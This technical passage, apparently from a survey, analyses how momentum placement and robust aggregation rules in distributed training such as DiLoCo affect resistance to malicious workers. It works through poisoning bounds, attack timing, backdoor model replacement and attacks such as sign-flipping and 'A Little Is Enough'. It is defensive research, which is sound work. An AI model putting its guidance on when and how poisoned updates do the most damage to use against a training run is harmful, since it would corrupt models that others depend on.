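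The proof follows the distance D_t between the poisoned and clean models. In each round, the attacker adds at most α_tρ. The honest updates also differ, because they come from two different models, and this can increase the existing distance by a factor of up to 1 + α_t dc. Together these give

D_t ≤ (1 + α_t dc)D_{t−1} + α_tρ.

In this bound, each error is multiplied by the factors from all later rounds, so early errors are the most dangerous. A higher outer rate raises the bound by increasing both the initial error and its later growth.

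The closed formula is wrong for learning rates between 0 and 1, which include all the rates in the paper's main experiments. Its last step uses the inequality 1 + α_t dc ≤ (1+dc)^{α_t}, which holds for rates of at least 1 but reverses between 0 and 1. With dc = 100 and two rounds at a rate of 0.1, the formula gives a distance of only 0.5ρ, but the recurrence allows 1.2ρ, and a loss that curves downwards can reach that distance. Replacing (1+dc)^Λ(T) with e^(dcΛ(T)) repairs the bound. The paper's appendix also has a round-by-round calculation based on the recurrence, which avoids the faulty step.

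Even a correct version of the formula would be a poor guide to the likely damage. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their radius may not be tight, and a rough calculation shows that it can be very loose. They calculate c = 1/4 for a single-layer classifier. With that value, 8,000 weights and their image-training schedule, whose learning rates add up to about 240, the printed formula gives a number with about 800 digits. In their image experiments, which used a network of seven million weights, the measured distance was 73,000 under simple clipping.

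The bound is loose because it assumes that honest training always drives the two models apart, even though training on a parabola pulls them together. *SparseFed*'s defence clips each update, which limits ρ. It also lets the server change only the k weights with the largest combined updates, which reduces the growth factor by replacing d with at most 2k. The experiments use momentum of 0.9, but the theory does not cover momentum, so the radius has no term for the part of a malicious update that momentum carries into later rounds.

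*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bounds the effect of an attack confined to one round. All the attackers send boosted updates in that round and behave honestly in all others. In every round, the server limits the length of the whole weight vector and then adds random noise to each weight. The proof bounds how easily the clean and poisoned models could be told apart, and each honest round after the attack multiplies that bound by a factor below 1.

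That factor depends only on the ratio of the length limit to the noise. At a ratio of 2, it is about 0.954, so 20 honest rounds lower the bound by about 60%. At a ratio of 3, they lower it by only 5%. Xie and colleagues likewise found that, above a certain ratio, extra rounds barely improve the certificate. The proof does not account for honest workers repairing the difference, so the guaranteed recovery comes from noise masking it.

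The guarantee does not apply to DiLoCo because it assumes a convex loss. The experiments use logistic regression, which meets this condition. More importantly for momentum, the proof assumes that after the attack, the clean and poisoned runs differ only in their weights. With DiLoCo's outer optimizer, their momentum buffers would also differ, and noise on the weights would not hide that difference. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the analysis to attacks that recur at a fixed frequency, but this would have the same problem.

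### Which rates training favours

Teams usually choose α for performance, and there are good reasons to choose a large one. On a parabola without momentum, the error is multiplied by 1 − αλ each round. If the inner learning rate is so small that λ is 0.1, raising α from 1 to 2 doubles the progress per round. A large outer rate can thus make up for an inner rate that is too small, though not for one that is too large. Khaled and colleagues analyzed the worst case for convex problems in which every worker draws from the same data and uses plain stochastic gradient descent, and they found no benefit from outer rates below 1.

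Practitioners rarely use rates above 1, and Khaled and colleagues suggest that momentum already does the same job. Their theorem for heavy-ball momentum limits the effective rate α/(1−β) instead of α. When the effective rate is at least 1, it requires

ηL[1 + (α/(1−β) − 1)H] ≤ 1/4 and ηLH · αβ/(1−β) ≤ 1/16,

where η is the inner learning rate and L the largest curvature of the loss. At DiLoCo's α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the second condition keeps ηLH below about 0.01. Since λ cannot exceed ηLH, the theorem then covers only training in which honest workers remove at most 1% of an error per round. The effects of a poisoned round last for dozens of rounds in that regime, as in the earlier example at λ = 0.01.

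These conditions are sufficient for the proof but not necessary for stable training. They still show that the safe range for α depends on β, so a team that raises momentum from 0.9 to 0.95 has to halve α to keep the same effective rate. Halving α leaves the total push from a poisoned round at 7p, but the push arrives more slowly.

Noise is the main argument for a lower outer rate. Another of their bounds favours a rate well below 1 when random variation in the gradients outweighs the remaining progress, as it may near the end of training. In an experiment on a 50-dimensional quadratic problem, the best rate fell from 1.0 to 0.1 as the researchers increased the noise.

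That advice did not hold for their language models. Khaled and colleagues compared a constant outer rate with a cosine decay and with a linear decay after a plateau, tuning the peak rate for each, and the constant rate performed best. They left out warm-up because they had always found it harmful. With Nesterov momentum, they selected α = 0.7 from a range of 0.1 to 2.0, the same value DiLoCo originally used.

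A constant outer rate may work because the workers in these experiments lower their own learning rate over time, which already shrinks their pseudo-gradients. Fan and Zhang attribute this reasoning to the original DiLoCo paper. But it assumes that every worker follows the inner schedule. A malicious worker can ignore that schedule, so it reliably shrinks only the honest workers' contributions, while lowering the outer rate α would shrink everyone's.

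The best constant outer rate also depends on the number of workers. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tuned DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight workers on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. With β fixed at 0.9, the best outer rate rose with the number of workers and with the number of inner steps per round. It hardly changed with model size, at least from 335 million parameters up. The rise with longer rounds surprised the researchers, because workers that train alone for longer may drift further apart.

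Disagreement between workers may explain part of the first pattern. Khaled and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between workers' pseudo-gradients fell from 30% with two workers to 10% with sixteen. If all the updates are equally long, their average is about 81% as long as each update with two workers and 40% with sixteen. A larger α would compensate for this shrinkage.

For an attacker whose update length is limited, extra workers still help the defence overall. Going from one worker to eight divides one update's weight in the average by eight, while the best outer rate could rise at most fivefold within the range of 0.2 to 1.0 that Charles and colleagues tested in their main experiments. But the dilution is less than proportional to the number of workers. With sixteen workers and a similarity of 10%, a malicious update of ordinary length contributes a vector about 16%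 as long as the honest average, not 6%. Charles and colleagues also did not clip the outer updates, and without clipping a malicious worker can overcome any dilution by sending a longer update.

### Schedules for the momentum itself

*Pier* changes both the outer momentum coefficient β and the outer learning rate during training. For the first 10% of the run, all workers share gradients at every step. During this phase, the system adds the change in the weights over each interval to the outer momentum buffer but does not use the buffer yet. It then switches to DiLoCo-style rounds with β = 0.99, lowers β to 0.95 at 15% of the run, and lowers it again to 0.9 at 20%. The outer learning rate rises from 0 to 1 between 10% and 20% of the run, is then set to 1.1 until 80%, and is 0.9 after that.

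Fan and Zhang designed this schedule to smooth the switch, which had caused a sudden jump in the loss. On a model of 1.5 billion parameters, *Pier* reached a validation loss of 2.49, compared with 2.60 for their DiLoCo baseline and 2.48 for conventional training. Fan and Zhang changed the outer rate, the momentum and the starting buffer together, so this comparison doesn't show which change helped. It also doesn't settle the disagreement with Khaled and colleagues about warm-up, because *Pier*'s outer optimizer starts from a full buffer and a partly trained model.

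When β also changes, the power of β in the formula becomes the product of its values in each round. *Pier*'s usual setup has 100,000 steps and an interval of 50, so β stays at 0.99 for 100 rounds after the switch. Suppose a malicious displacement p enters the buffer just before the switch. While the outer rate is near zero, the buffer loses only 1% of it per round. If honest updates don't correct the movement, p shifts the weights by about 17p in total, compared with 11p for a poisoned round in the middle of the run, at α = 1.1 and β = 0.9.

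*Pier* ran on supercomputers with trusted machines, so this was not a practical danger there. On an open network, the same schedule would make the rounds around the switch attractive to attackers. Clearing the momentum buffer at the switch would remove the malicious updates stored in it, but it would also discard the momentum that the warm-up was meant to build.

### Early and late attacks

The earlier an attack comes, the more of its momentum tail is applied before training ends, but the more time honest training has to correct the damage. With constant outer settings, an attack does the most damage if the deviation it causes peaks just as training ends. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, that means attacking in the last round for λ = 1, the fourth-to-last for λ = 0.1 and the twelfth-to-last for λ = 0.01.

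The inner schedule makes late attacks stronger than this calculation suggests. Charles and colleagues decay the workers' learning rate to 5% of its peak in their experiments. In the quadratic model, this reduces a λ of 0.1 to about 0.005, so late damage lasts as long as it would in a much flatter direction.

Honest updates also become shorter as the workers' inner learning rate falls, so a fixed limit on update length gives an attacker more relative influence. Panda and colleagues warn that when this rate is nearly zero, a malicious update at the limit can be hundreds of times larger than the honest ones. If honest updates had filled the limit at the peak rate, the ratio would be closer to 20 when the rate is 5% of its peak. The same problem can occur at the start of training if the inner rate begins near zero.

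Their remedy is to multiply the length limit by the current learning rate. In an image-classification test with colluding attackers, this lowered the attack's success from 100% to 81.4% when the server used a trimmed mean. With Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum and a trimmed mean, success fell to 81.8%. The attack still worked most of the time, so matching the limit to the schedule is only a partial defense. In DiLoCo, the limit would have to follow the inner rate, because honest updates shrink even though the outer rate is usually constant.

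Early attacks are harder to judge. In the recurrence of Panda and colleagues, a small early error can grow throughout training, while in the quadratic model it shrinks wherever honest workers correct it. The quadratic approximation is least reliable early in a run, so a large early push might still send training towards a different final model. For backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found model replacement more effective near convergence. In their setting, the server picks participants at random, so an attacker cannot choose when to attack, but a DiLoCo worker normally takes part in every round and can wait until the end of the schedule.

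## What the convergence proofs say about momentum before and after aggregation

The calculations so far start from a malicious contribution p that has already survived aggregation. Convergence proofs cover aggregation itself, bounding how far malicious workers can push the combined update and how good a model training can still reach. In these proofs, momentum that the workers keep makes a robust aggregation rule more effective, while momentum that the server adds after aggregation loosens the guarantee. The proofs assume one gradient per round, so they do not apply directly to DiLoCo.

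### Why a defence needs memory

Suppose that in every round, about 90% of the workers send 1 for a particular weight and 10% send −9. The workers may all be honest but have noisy data, so that each sends −9 about one time in ten and the true average gradient is 0. Or the same tenth of the workers may be malicious and send −9 every time, in which case the honest average is 1. A server that looks at each round separately receives much the same numbers in both cases, so any rule it uses must be wrong in at least one of them. A server that follows each worker over time can easily tell the two cases apart, because an honest worker would almost never send −9 twenty times in a row.

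Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity limits how accurate training can be. Their theorem covers every *permutation-invariant* algorithm, meaning one whose result doesn't change when the workers' messages are shuffled within each round. For any such algorithm, there is a problem with a bowl-shaped loss on which the expected error stays above a constant times δσ²/μ, however long training runs. Here δ is the share of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ is the smallest curvature of the bowl.

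The example shows where this expression comes from. If all the workers are honest, σ² is 9, so δσ² is 0.9, close to the squared gap of 1 between the two possible averages. On a parabola with curvature μ, a constant gradient error b moves the point where training settles by b/μ and raises the loss there by b²/(2μ). In a *time-coupled* attack of this kind, each round's bias is small enough to pass as noise but always points the same way.

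The theorem also seems to cover a median followed by outer momentum, because the server's buffer stores only information about past medians, and shuffling the workers does not change those. This fits the earlier calculation that a constant push p shifts the weights by p/λ whatever the outer momentum. Over 128 rounds, the proof's condition δn ≥ 4(1 + log t) requires at least 24 malicious workers, so the proof does not formally apply to a run with eight workers, although the same ambiguity exists there.

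Memory helps only if the malicious workers stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to every algorithm if a different set of workers can turn malicious in each round. They suggest registering participants in advance so an attacker cannot keep returning under new names.

### How worker-side momentum exposes a steady bias

If each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients, the noise partly cancels but the true gradient does not. With independent noise and weights that barely move, the spread between honest workers is multiplied by √((1−β)/(1+β)), where β is the momentum coefficient. The same factor appears in the bounds in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026).

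Suppose five of 25 workers are malicious, and the honest workers' estimates of one weight's gradient have a standard deviation of 10 around the true value of 1. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the malicious workers all send a value slightly off the honest mean. If they choose 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, they send −14, and about one honest worker in 15 sends something even lower. The table treats the honest values as normally distributed. Its last column assumes that the attackers adapt to stay 1.5 standard deviations of the honest values below the mean.

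| Worker momentum β | Honest spread | Distance of a fixed −14 from the honest mean | Median if the attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.5 spreads | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 spreads | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 6.5 spreads | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 21 spreads | 0.8 |

Without worker momentum, the median has the wrong sign, so each step makes the model worse. Worker momentum with β = 0.9 gives the median the right sign, even after the attackers adapt. Server momentum would not correct the sign, because the median would still be −2.2 in every round, and a plain-sum buffer with β = 0.9 would build it up to −22.

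Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for identically distributed data. They require an aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most cδρ², where c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest messages. Worker momentum reduces ρ². If the learning rate η is smaller for longer planned runs and the workers set 1 − β = 8Lη, where L is the largest curvature of the loss, the average squared gradient over T rounds shrinks roughly as √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T). This removes the lasting error from the lower bound, but malicious workers still slow training.

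The guarantee pairs high momentum with a small learning rate. With β = 0.9, it sets η to 1/(80L), whereas plain gradient descent on a parabola is stable for learning rates up to 2/L. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend more momentum and a lower learning rate as the share of malicious workers rises.

#### Variance relative to the gradient

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) reached the same conclusion from the conditions older robust aggregation rules require. Krum and the median have guarantees only if the variance of honest gradients is small compared with the squared length of the true gradient. With eight workers, one of them malicious, the variance must be below about 1/20 of the squared length for Krum and below 1/7 for the median.

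Workers in El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault's method send plain sums of past gradients, so momentum increases the variance. At β = 0.9, the variance of independent noise grows by a factor of 5.3, while a steady gradient grows tenfold in length and so a hundredfold in squared length. The ratio of variance to squared gradient length therefore falls by a factor of 19. The published version, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), also stresses that the method reduces this ratio despite raising the variance.

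The benefit depends on successive gradients pointing the same way. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this with a "straightness" term, the sum of the dot products between the current gradient and earlier ones. If the gradient reversed every round, momentum's running sum would cancel most of the signal but keep the noise, and the ratio would rise by a factor of 19. They therefore call worker-side momentum a "double-edged sword" and suggest switching to server-side momentum when the training path curves too much.

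Their measurements also show that the older guarantees rarely apply. In 394 of 400 runs under attack, the variance condition never held. In the other six, it held for at most four of 3,000 steps. Worker momentum might still help in such runs by making the honest messages more alike, but that benefit would not follow from the original guarantees for Krum and the median.

#### Resilient averaging

Farhadkhani and colleagues avoid that condition by treating the rule separately from the noise. Their definition of *resilient averaging* requires the rule's output to differ from the honest average by at most q (λ in their notation) times the largest distance between two honest messages. No rule can have a q below f/(n−f), where f is the number of malicious workers among n.

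With one malicious worker in eight, that limit is 0.14. For any model with at least 28 weights, the coefficient is 0.29 for averaging the tightest cluster of seven messages, 0.76 for the trimmed mean, 2.1 for a variant of Krum and 3.0 for the median. These coefficients describe worst cases across all weights together, which is why the median does much worse here than in the one-weight example.

Their convergence theorem holds for any number of malicious workers below half. It bounds the average squared gradient by a quantity of order

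√(σ²/T × [1/(n−f) + q²(n−f)]).

For the eight workers above, this is about nine times higher with the median than with the tightest-cluster average. With both, it falls towards zero as T grows if the honest workers draw from the same data.

The proof also shows a drawback of worker momentum. Raising β reduces the *drift*, the distance of each honest worker's running average from the others. But it increases the *deviation*, the distance of their common average from the current gradient, because that average includes gradients computed at older weights. A lower learning rate keeps the deviation small, so Farhadkhani and colleagues also tie β to the learning rate.

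One way to reduce the deviation is to compute each new batch's gradient at both the old and the new weights and use the difference to update the old average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient then declines as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). In DiLoCo, a direct equivalent would require a second set of H inner steps from the old weights, roughly doubling the computation.

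### Clipping around the previous aggregate

Centred clipping uses history in another way. The server starts from the previous round's aggregate v and computes

v + (1/n) Σ (m_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖),

where m_i is worker i's message and τ is the largest distance that the server leaves unclipped. One worker can therefore shift the result by at most τ/n. The server can repeat the step from the new point, but Karimireddy and colleagues show that one pass is enough if v already lies about as close to the honest average as honest messages lie to one another. Slowly changing running averages make this more likely.

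The previous aggregate does not depend on which worker sent which message, so clipping raw gradients around it remains permutation-invariant. The lower bound still applies, and the rule needs worker momentum to resist time-coupled attacks. Momentum also allows a smaller τ because it brings honest messages closer together.

The reference point v can carry a little of an attack's effect into later rounds. If the honest messages lie close enough to v to escape clipping, their contribution does not depend on v, so an attack that stops after one round has no lasting effect in the aggregation rule. A persistent attacker gains slightly, because the server clips its next message around a point the attacker has already moved. With one malicious worker in eight, the shift grows from τ/8 in the first round to τ/7 in the long run.

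The formal guarantee is weak for small groups because it requires that at most 10% of workers be malicious, and one in eight is already 12.5%. At exactly 10%, its bound on the squared error includes a term of 400ρ², which allows a typical error of 20ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize these constants. Xu and colleagues add a counterexample for a fixed τ. If every honest worker sends 0 and every malicious worker sends τ/2, the server clips nothing and returns a non-zero result, even though the honest workers agree perfectly.

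### When honest workers have different data

Running averages remove noise, but not lasting differences between workers. Suppose the workers in the earlier example also have fixed offsets with a standard deviation of 3 because their data differ. Their total spread is 10.4 without momentum, 3.8 at β = 0.9 and 3.1 at β = 0.99. More momentum cannot bring the spread below 3, so an attacker can still hide malicious updates within it.

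If workers send plain sums, their vectors move apart. At β = 0.9, the offsets grow from 3 to 30, while the noise grows only from 10 to 23. The true gradient also grows tenfold, so the offsets stay the same size relative to it. Xu and colleagues cite this drift, which earlier work had identified, as a reason to keep momentum at the server. However, server momentum does not bring the gradients closer together before aggregation.

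The bound for worker momentum in Malinovsky and colleagues' paper contains a noise term, which shrinks as β rises, and a term proportional to the lasting difference between workers, which raising β does not reduce. With a fixed share of malicious workers, no choice of momentum or step size removes the second term, and in general no method can avoid some error of this kind.

### Momentum after aggregation

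Xu and colleagues call their server-side procedure, described earlier, Byrd-NAFL. Let P be the output of its robust rule and g the true gradient. Their assumption on the rule has two parts:

⟨E[P], g⟩ ≥ ρ‖g‖²

E‖P‖² ≤ c₁‖g‖² + c₂

The first condition keeps the average output pointing at least partly along the true gradient. Here ρ measures alignment, not the distance between messages as before, and equals 1 if the output is correct on average. The second condition limits the output's size, and c₂ covers the noise and malicious influence that remain when the true gradient is zero. P may be biased as long as it meets both conditions.

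Theorem 1 then bounds the average squared gradient over K rounds by

2(1−β)Δ/(ραK) + Lφc₂α/((1−β)ρ), where φ = 1 + 2β²/(1−β).

Δ is the initial loss minus the minimum loss, and α is the server's step size. The first term measures how much of the starting error remains, and the second is the *error floor* at that step size. Theorem 2 gives the same bound for heavy-ball momentum, except that φ = 1 + 2β/(1−β).

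At β = 0.9, φ is 17.2 for Nesterov and 19 for heavy-ball. The table compares the two terms with their values without momentum.

| Method at β = 0.9 | Starting-error term | Error-floor term |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov, same step size | 0.1 times | 172 times |
| Heavy-ball, same step size | 0.1 times | 190 times |
| Nesterov, step size divided by ten | unchanged | 17.2 times |
| Heavy-ball, step size divided by ten | unchanged | 19 times |

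The last two rows keep the effective step size α/(1−β) equal to that of the run without momentum. If each method used the step size that minimizes its own bound, the Nesterov bound would be √17.2 (about 4.1) times the bound without momentum. The theorem therefore does not prove that momentum helps once the step size is well tuned, although Xu and colleagues found that momentum sped up training in most of their experiments.

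#### Where the factor comes from

The proof follows an auxiliary point v, which is where the weights would be if all the momentum stored in the buffer had already been applied. Each new aggregate P immediately moves v by the full effective step, αP/(1−β). The actual weights lag behind v by αβ²/(1−β) times the buffer. After one poisoned round, this lag equals the remaining movement calculated earlier, which is 5.67p at α = 0.7 and β = 0.9.

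Workers measure gradients at the actual weights, which lag behind v. The proof allows for the largest error this lag could cause, which adds 2β²/(1−β) to φ. For heavy-ball momentum, the lag is proportional to β instead of β², which is why its factor is slightly larger.

The numbers in the table describe upper bounds, not measured increases in error. Old gradients often point in useful directions in practice, but the proof has to cover the worst case. In the three directions worked out earlier, momentum at the same step size increased the summed squared deviation less than tenfold, while the bound rose 172-fold.

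#### The error that remains at any step size

The error-floor term shrinks with α, so it is not a fixed floor. But the alignment assumption usually fails near a minimum, where the true gradient becomes smaller than the rule's error. Xu and colleagues therefore add a version of the result that holds everywhere, with an extra term 2κ(σ² + ω²) that no choice of α or β reduces. Here κ describes the rule, σ² is the noise variance and ω² measures the differences between workers' data.

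With one malicious worker in eight, the trimmed mean has κ = 7/6. The permanent part of the bound is then 2.3 times the combined variance, so the guarantee is uninformative once the squared gradient falls below that level. Worker-side momentum would reduce the noise part of the variance before aggregation, by up to 19-fold at β = 0.9, but server momentum cannot do this because it is applied after aggregation.

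### Where the two placements agree and part

With plain averaging and honest workers, it makes no difference whether momentum is applied before or after aggregation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that averaging is linear, so the average of the workers' running sums equals the running sum of their averages. With a median, the two differ. Suppose momentum is a plain running sum with β = 0.9, and three honest workers A, B and C send the following gradients over two rounds.

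| | A | B | C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 gradient | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Round 2 gradient | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Worker's sum after round 2 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 9.9 |

If the server keeps the momentum, its buffer after round 2 is 0.9 × 4 + 4 = 7.6 with averages, the same as with worker-side momentum. With medians, the server's buffer is 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 3.8, whereas the median of the workers' momentum sums is 9.9. The results differ because a median taken in each round discards different workers' gradients each time, while a median of the sums keeps or discards a worker's whole history.

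An attacker can make it matter whether momentum is applied before or after aggregation, even under plain averaging. The equality between the two placements assumes that every worker builds its message from its past gradients, and a malicious worker can ignore this rule for a single round.

#### One bad gradient or one false message

If an honest worker computes one bad gradient, perhaps from a corrupted batch, and adds it to its running average, it keeps sending part of the error in later messages. If an attacker instead replaces one outgoing message but leaves the running average intact, the next message is clean.

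The table shows how a disturbance of the same size p moves through each design under plain averaging, with heavy-ball momentum, β = 0.9 and weighted averages. It leaves out honest corrections, and its numbers are shares of the total push.

| Disturbance | First round | Second round | Third round | All later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, momentum at the server | 10% | 9% | 8% | 73% |
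| One bad gradient inside a worker's running average | 10% | 9% | 8% | 73% |
| One false message, momentum at the workers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three move the model by the same total amount at the same effective learning rate. With worker-side momentum, a false message therefore takes full effect at once and is not carried into later updates.

A robust rule changes the comparison because, with momentum at the server, it can limit a false message only once, before the message enters the buffer, whereas it can limit the effect of a bad gradient in a worker's running average every round. If the contamination starts at 100 times the spread among honest workers, it takes about 44 rounds to shrink to the size of that spread. A rule that rejects outliers would ignore this worker for most of that time and then let the small remainder through.

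Against a deliberate one-round attack, worker momentum helps mainly by reducing p, the part of the attack that can survive aggregation. If p is proportional to the spread among honest workers, worker momentum at β = 0.9 makes it 0.23 times as large. At an effective rate of 7, an attack that moves the weights by 7 units in total with server momentum would move them by about 1.6 with worker momentum. This estimate assumes independent noise and identical data.

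The weights can still swing after such an attack because honest workers' running averages contain gradients from before the displacement, so their correction builds up slowly and then overshoots. But if the server restores the earlier weights immediately after a false message, it has no poisoned buffer of its own to clear. If a bad gradient entered a worker's running average, that worker would also have to reset its momentum.

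### Recent variants

In *double momentum*, each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. Li, Liu and Yi (2026) proved in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* that the second average has roughly half the variance of an ordinary running average when each new gradient has a small weight. They designed the method for compressed messages, where it also reduces the bias from compression.

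The lower variance comes with a longer delay. If each average gives its newest input a weight of 0.1, the mean age of a gradient is 18 steps in the double average and nine in the single one. Raising β from 0.9 to about 0.95 in a single average gives almost the same variance and delay as double averaging. Double averaging also delays the peak influence of a bad gradient, which would make up only 1% of the worker's next message but 3.9% eight or nine rounds later, before fading.

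*Delayed momentum* addresses rounds in which only some workers take part. If three of eight workers are malicious and the server picks three at random each round, malicious workers form a majority in 29% of rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) has the server store every worker's latest running average and aggregate all of them each round, including those of absent workers. As long as most workers are honest, most of the averages in every aggregation then come from honest workers.

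The server's stored messages are another form of memory. If each worker takes part with probability s, a false message stays in use for 1/s rounds on average, or ten rounds at s = 0.1. It keeps its full size until the worker's next message replaces it, whereas a momentum tail fades gradually, but the robust rule can limit its effect each round. Otsuka and colleagues prove that the lasting error grows in proportion to 1/s when workers' data differ, and that no algorithm can avoid this dependence under random participation. This dependence disappears when the data are identical.

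*Normalized momentum* fixes the length of every server step, so whatever survives aggregation can affect the step's direction but not its length. When the workers keep the momentum, this limits the damage from one false message. Malinovsky and colleagues trace the use of normalized momentum with robustly aggregated worker momentum to Yang and colleagues in 2024 and Bolatov and colleagues in 2026.

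Normalization would protect less if the server applied it to its own momentum buffer. Suppose honest pseudo-gradients have a steady length of 1, so that a plain-sum buffer with β = 0.9 has a length of 10. A poisoned update of length 100 in the opposite direction would then make the server take normal-length steps in the wrong direction for about 22 rounds. To avoid this, the server would have to limit the update before adding it to the buffer.

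Byzantine-robust Muon extends this approach to Muon, an optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Muon replaces the momentum matrix with one that has the same main directions, all at equal strength. A malicious contribution therefore cannot dominate a step by being very strong in one direction, though it can still change which directions the step contains.

Malinovsky and colleagues show that robust aggregation of worker momentum works with this kind of step, and their theorem allows workers to have different data. At β = 0.9, worker momentum reduces the theorem's noise terms to 0.23 of their original size but multiplies the term for outdated gradients by 37 at a fixed step length. Worker momentum thus has a delay penalty similar to the one in Xu and colleagues' theorems, but it also makes the messages easier to aggregate safely.

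### From gradients to pseudo-gradients

DiLoCo already averages over time within each round. If the gradient stayed constant for 500 inner steps and only the noise varied, summing the steps would reduce the variance-to-norm ratio by a factor of 500. A running average of single gradients would need β = 0.996 for the same effect. An attacker would then have little noise in which to disguise a malicious update.

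Real pseudo-gradients agree much less than this suggests. Khaled and colleagues measured similarities of 30% and 10%. If each pseudo-gradient consists of a shared part and an unrelated part, these similarities mean that the squared length of the unrelated part is between 2.3 and 9 times that of the shared part. With one attacker in eight, the median's guarantee holds only if this ratio is below 0.14.

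Momentum across outer rounds could reduce this ratio, but only if the disagreement between workers is new in each round. If it comes from lasting differences in their data, averaging over more rounds will not help. Similarity measured within single rounds cannot distinguish these cases, but an experiment could do so by checking whether each worker's difference from the average points the same way in successive rounds.

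The inner optimizer's momentum does not help here, because it fades within a small part of a round and the worker never sends it. In DiLoCo, an honest worker's corrupted batch therefore mainly affects one pseudo-gradient, and the server's momentum buffer carries that effect into later rounds.

A version of DiLoCo with worker-side outer momentum is easy to write down. Each worker would keep its own buffer u_i, update it with its pseudo-gradient P_i and send βu_i + P_i. The server would apply a robust rule F and subtract α times the result:

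u_i ← βu_i + P_i

θ ← θ − αF(βu_1 + P_1, …, βu_n + P_n)

With plain averaging and honest workers, this is exactly DiLoCo. With a robust rule, the defence can use the workers' histories. Each worker would need to store one more model-sized vector, and a worker that joined late would start with an empty buffer.

Nesterov's extra weight on the newest round makes the averaging slightly less effective. At β = 0.9, independent noise relative to a steady signal would fall to 0.27 of its original size, compared with 0.23 for heavy-ball. The variance-to-norm ratio would fall about 14-fold, from between 2.3 and 9 to between 0.16 and 0.64. Even if all the disagreement were independent noise, the lower end of that range would still be slightly too high for the median's guarantee, and the upper end would be far too high.

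The theorems' step sizes are also far from DiLoCo's. In the quadratic model, a pseudo-gradient behaves like the gradient of a function with curvature λ, where λ is the fraction of an error that honest workers remove in one round. Even with a perfect aggregation rule, Xu and colleagues' condition at β = 0.9 limits α to 1/(172λ). With α = 0.7, the condition holds only if λ is below about 0.008 in every direction. Khaled and colleagues' theorem for honest workers had a similar limit of about 0.01.

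DiLoCo's usual settings fall outside these limits. Training is stable there, but none of these theorems guarantees how a run would behave under attack, whether momentum is applied before or after aggregation. The reasoning about noise and memory still applies to pseudo-gradients, but the size of the benefit depends on how much honest workers disagree and how long each disagreement lasts.

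## Experiments with malicious workers

None of the theorems covers DiLoCo's usual settings, so evidence about momentum under attack has to come from experiments. Most measure how accurate the model becomes when malicious workers attack in every round. A few track the model after an attack in a single round. These single-round experiments are more relevant to the momentum tail, but their servers seem to have used no momentum.

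### Nesterov momentum behind a robust rule

The closest test to DiLoCo's outer step is the one that Xu and colleagues ran on Byrd-NAFL, their method with Nesterov momentum at the server. They used three classification tasks:

| Task | Model | Workers | Malicious share | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-5, a small image network | 500 | 30% or 40% | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18, a larger image network | 40 | 20% or 30% | 6,000 |
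| Sentiment140 (the mood of tweets) | A small Transformer | 20 | 40% | 6,000 |

Each worker sends one gradient per step, and Krum is the main aggregation rule. The malicious workers attack throughout training. In *label flipping*, they compute gradients from wrongly labelled data. In *sign-flipping*, they send the negative of the honest workers' average gradient. In *Fall of Empires*, they send ten times that vector.

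On Sentiment140, Byrd-NAFL reached 80.21% accuracy without an attack, 79.54% under Fall of Empires and 76.93% under sign-flipping. The best of eight competing methods stayed near 73%. Byrd-NAFL also learned faster on CIFAR-10. The next table shows how many steps four methods took to reach a common target of 52% or 53% accuracy with 30% malicious workers. The step counts are calculated from the amount of data each worker had sent by then.

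| Method | No attack | Fall of Empires | Label flipping | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 3,240 | 3,600 | 3,360 | Not within 6,000 |
| Heavy-ball at the server | 3,060 | 3,360 | 3,060 | Not within 6,000 |
| Heavy-ball at the workers | 2,460 | 2,520 | 2,520 | 3,600 |
| Nesterov at the server | 1,320 | 1,380 | 1,500 | 2,340 |

Worker momentum withstood sign-flipping better than heavy-ball momentum at the server, as the theory predicts. But Nesterov momentum at the server withstood it better than both, so where momentum is applied can't fully explain the results.

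Part of the advantage may come from larger steps. Xu and colleagues tuned each method separately, choosing the settings that gave the best accuracy under sign-flipping. On Sentiment140, this gave Byrd-NAFL an effective learning rate of 0.033, compared with 0.001 for plain descent. Plain descent could also have had a rate of 0.05 or 0.1 but did better at 0.001, so the tuning was fair in that respect. However, the results compare well-tuned methods and do not isolate the effect of momentum at a fixed effective rate.

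On MNIST, tuning chose the same step size (0.01) and momentum (0.95) for Nesterov and heavy-ball at the server. With 30% of workers flipping signs, Nesterov reached the target in about 80 steps and heavy-ball in 400. This gap is odd because, by the published formulas, both should take nearly equal steps once their buffers have filled, at an effective rate of 0.2. Heavy-ball was even slightly slower than plain descent at a rate of 0.01, which took 320 steps. The heavy-ball buffer may have stored a weighted average instead of a plain sum, which would make its effective rate 0.01 as well, but this is a guess.

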